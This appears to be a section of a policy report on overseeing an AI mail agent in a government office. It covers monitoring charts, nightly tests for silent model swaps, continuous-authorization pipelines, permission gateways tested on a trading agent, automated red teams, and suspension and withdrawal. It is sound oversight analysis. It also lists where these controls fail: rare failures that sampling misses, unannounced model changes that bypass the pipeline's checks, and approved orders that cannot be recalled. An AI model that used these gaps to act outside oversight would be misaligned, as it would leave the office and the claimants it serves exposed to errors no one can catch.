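This chart is useless for detecting the rarest failures. If the agent began disclosing a hidden address in one of every 10,000 replies, the sample would include one about once every 50 days. The office has to prevent such failures with controls outside the agent and stop the agent at the first one it finds.

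A nightly test can detect an unannounced change of model faster. The office could keep 100 ambiguous letters about people called Smith and run them all every night on a copy of the system. Suppose the agent normally passes 95% of them to staff, and an alarm sounds whenever it fails to pass on 12 or more. If nothing has changed, the alarm will sound about once in 230 nights. If a new model passes on only 85%, the alarm has an 84% chance of sounding on the first night, long before a notice from the provider would be due. The letters have to stay the same so that results can be compared between nights, which means they cannot replace the random sample of new mail.

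### Authorizing the process that makes the changes

Continuous authorization builds on this kind of monitoring. The authorization stays in force as long as current evidence supports it, without a full reassessment every few years. Carroll traces the military version to 2018, when Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained approval for its development pipeline instead of for each version of its software. Its developers could then release updates that passed the pipeline's checks without asking for a new authorization.

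The Defense Department requires a system seeking this status to have continuous monitoring of its controls, active defence against attacks, and secure development practices with automated testing. As of July 2025, it had not yet set the criteria for AI systems.

For the mail agent, the official might approve a pipeline for prompt edits. An engineer proposes an edit, software reruns the scripted tests and the comparison of deadlines, and the new prompt then handles 5% of the mail before it handles the rest. That 5% is 100 of the 2,000 letters a day, so the office would need 30 days without an error to show from this mail alone that the error rate is below 0.1%. An agent's pipeline is much slower than that of an ordinary program, which can pass its automated tests in minutes, wherever the evidence depends on people reading replies.

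A pipeline also controls only the changes that go through it. If the provider replaces the model without warning, none of these checks will run. Continuous authorization is therefore hard to justify for an agent that runs on a provider's model, unless the contract requires the provider to keep the same version.

### Permission that depends on current evidence

In most systems, a person has to notice that evidence has lapsed and reduce the agent's permissions. Shajari proposes that software do this. It takes in the state of the agent and its surroundings, the evidence and the conditions each item assumed, the organization's policy, and a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. An item of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

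valid(*e*, *t*) and applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

where *X*ₜ is the current state. The evidence that counts supports certain claims, such as "this model states deadlines correctly", and the policy turns the supported claims into permissions that never exceed the ceiling.

Whenever the permissions change, the software raises a version number. Each approved action carries the version number that was current when it was approved, and a gateway rejects the action if that number is out of date. If the mail agent switched to a new model, the 2,995-letter test would no longer apply. The policy might then let the agent draft replies but not send them, and the gateway would block any queued reply approved before the change.

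Shajari tested a prototype on a trading agent with a simulated broker. In normal markets the agent could place orders of up to $10,000 by itself, under a ceiling of $30,000. When the market moved outside the conditions of the agent's evaluation, the prototype cut the limit to $1,000, ended live trading and required human approval, although the agent had not changed. It restored the old permissions when the market returned to normal. Replacing the model also reduced the permissions, while changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. The gateway stopped an order approved under an old number from reaching the broker.

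Two policies produced different results from the same facts. The stricter one ended live trading, and the more permissive one kept it with a $5,000 limit. The official therefore still has to judge the risk, but the method requires them to write that judgement down in advance. This is an advantage because someone deciding during an incident may be tempted to keep the service running.

The results show that the software followed its rules in one kind of work, not that it prevents harm. People have to declare which evidence depends on which conditions. If nobody has declared that the deadline test assumes last year's law, the software won't respond to a new law. It must also receive notice of each change, so if the provider replaces a model unannounced, the new model would keep the old one's permissions. The prototype did not detect bad behaviour either. In the mail agent, the cumulative sum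 chart could detect it, and the nightly test could reveal the unannounced replacement.

Another weakness is the delay between checking an action and carrying it out. If permissions change just after the gateway has passed an order to an outside broker, the prototype cannot recall the order. Recalculating permissions took about 3.6 microseconds, so speed is unlikely to be a problem, but Shajari measured this on a different configuration from the trading one and excluded the time taken by networks, databases and the model itself.

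### The case against waiting

Retesting takes time, and Carroll argues that delay is also a security risk. A military program manager with an urgent fix often has two bad choices: decide that the change is not "significant", release it and ask forgiveness later, or hold it for months while the authorizing official reviews it. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because critical fixes were waiting for authorization. An office also harms people if it spends 30 days testing a corrected prompt for the mail agent while the old prompt gives a wrong deadline. It could send the affected letters to staff during the test.

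Carroll's main proposal is to have AI agents attack each system continuously throughout its life. Once a system meets a short list of critical controls, officials would stop treating the rest of NIST's catalogue as a checklist and rely on these automated red teams, which every program would budget for. Carroll concedes that people may trust the tools too much and that the tools make mistakes, but replies that today's assessors often work from checklists without understanding the technology. That reply is fair with regard to attacks, but a red team will not discover that the agent gives honest claimants the wrong date or that the office deletes its search results too early. Red teams therefore cannot replace random samples of ordinary mail or the routine controls on records.

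The other proposals are about reusing authorizations and assessments. An authorization from one military or intelligence official would let every service field the same system, except for systems on a "no list" such as nuclear command. An AI agent would collect new assessment reports from across the government and pass them to the red teams. Carroll warns that such an agent would hold a record of the government's weaknesses and wants to try it first on low-impact, unclassified systems. A more radical idea from the Defense Innovation Board would skip assessment before use and fine vendors when something goes wrong. Carroll rejects this idea because a fine cannot undo a leak of sensitive data.

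Automatic reuse fits poorly with Carroll's point that an authorization covers people, procedures and technology for one mission. An agent makes this problem worse. Another agency running the same code with the same settings could safely reuse the mail connector's scripted tests, but not the 0.1% bound, because that figure describes this office's letters. Carroll limits automatic reuse to the military and the intelligence agencies, whose missions are more alike, and leaves open whether civilian agencies should do the same.

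### Suspension and withdrawal

An official who can only approve an authorization or withdraw it may hesitate too long over a moderate problem, so the office should agree on smaller steps in advance. The harness can hold replies for review, switch off one tool or stop accepting letters, and the alarm can trigger any of these without waiting for a meeting. The office should reserve withdrawal for cases where it cannot restore the evidence, such as when a provider keeps changing the model and refuses to give notice. Carroll would go further and automatically remove systems whose owners leave known flaws unrepaired.

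The provider can also lose its standing with FedRAMP. Since July 2026, FedRAMP's marketplace has shown when a certified service is "in remediation" or under a corrective action plan, and such a plan can require the provider to get approval before significant changes. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) describes a spring 2026 proposal that would have given providers without proper incident procedures three months to fix the problem before they risked losing their certification. The benefits office should check the listing regularly, because its authorization depends partly on the provider's certification.

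When an organization permanently retires an agent, DoD wants it to dispose of the agent's data, model weights, test results and software, and notes that destroying the encryption keys destroys data stored in a cloud. The office has no weights to delete, but it has to revoke the agent's credentials, return half-finished letters to staff, erase the memory store and have the provider delete what it holds. It also has to keep the logs that federal records law covers, since a claimant may dispute a reply months later.

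The official can credibly threaten to withdraw the authorization only if the office can manage without the agent. If a letter takes ten minutes by hand, 2,000 letters a day take 333 hours, which is work for more than 40 people. An office that has moved those people to other work will find reasons to keep a failing agent running. The official could require a tested fallback as a condition of the authorization, with enough trained staff to answer the urgent letters and a standard notice that extends the deadlines for everyone else.
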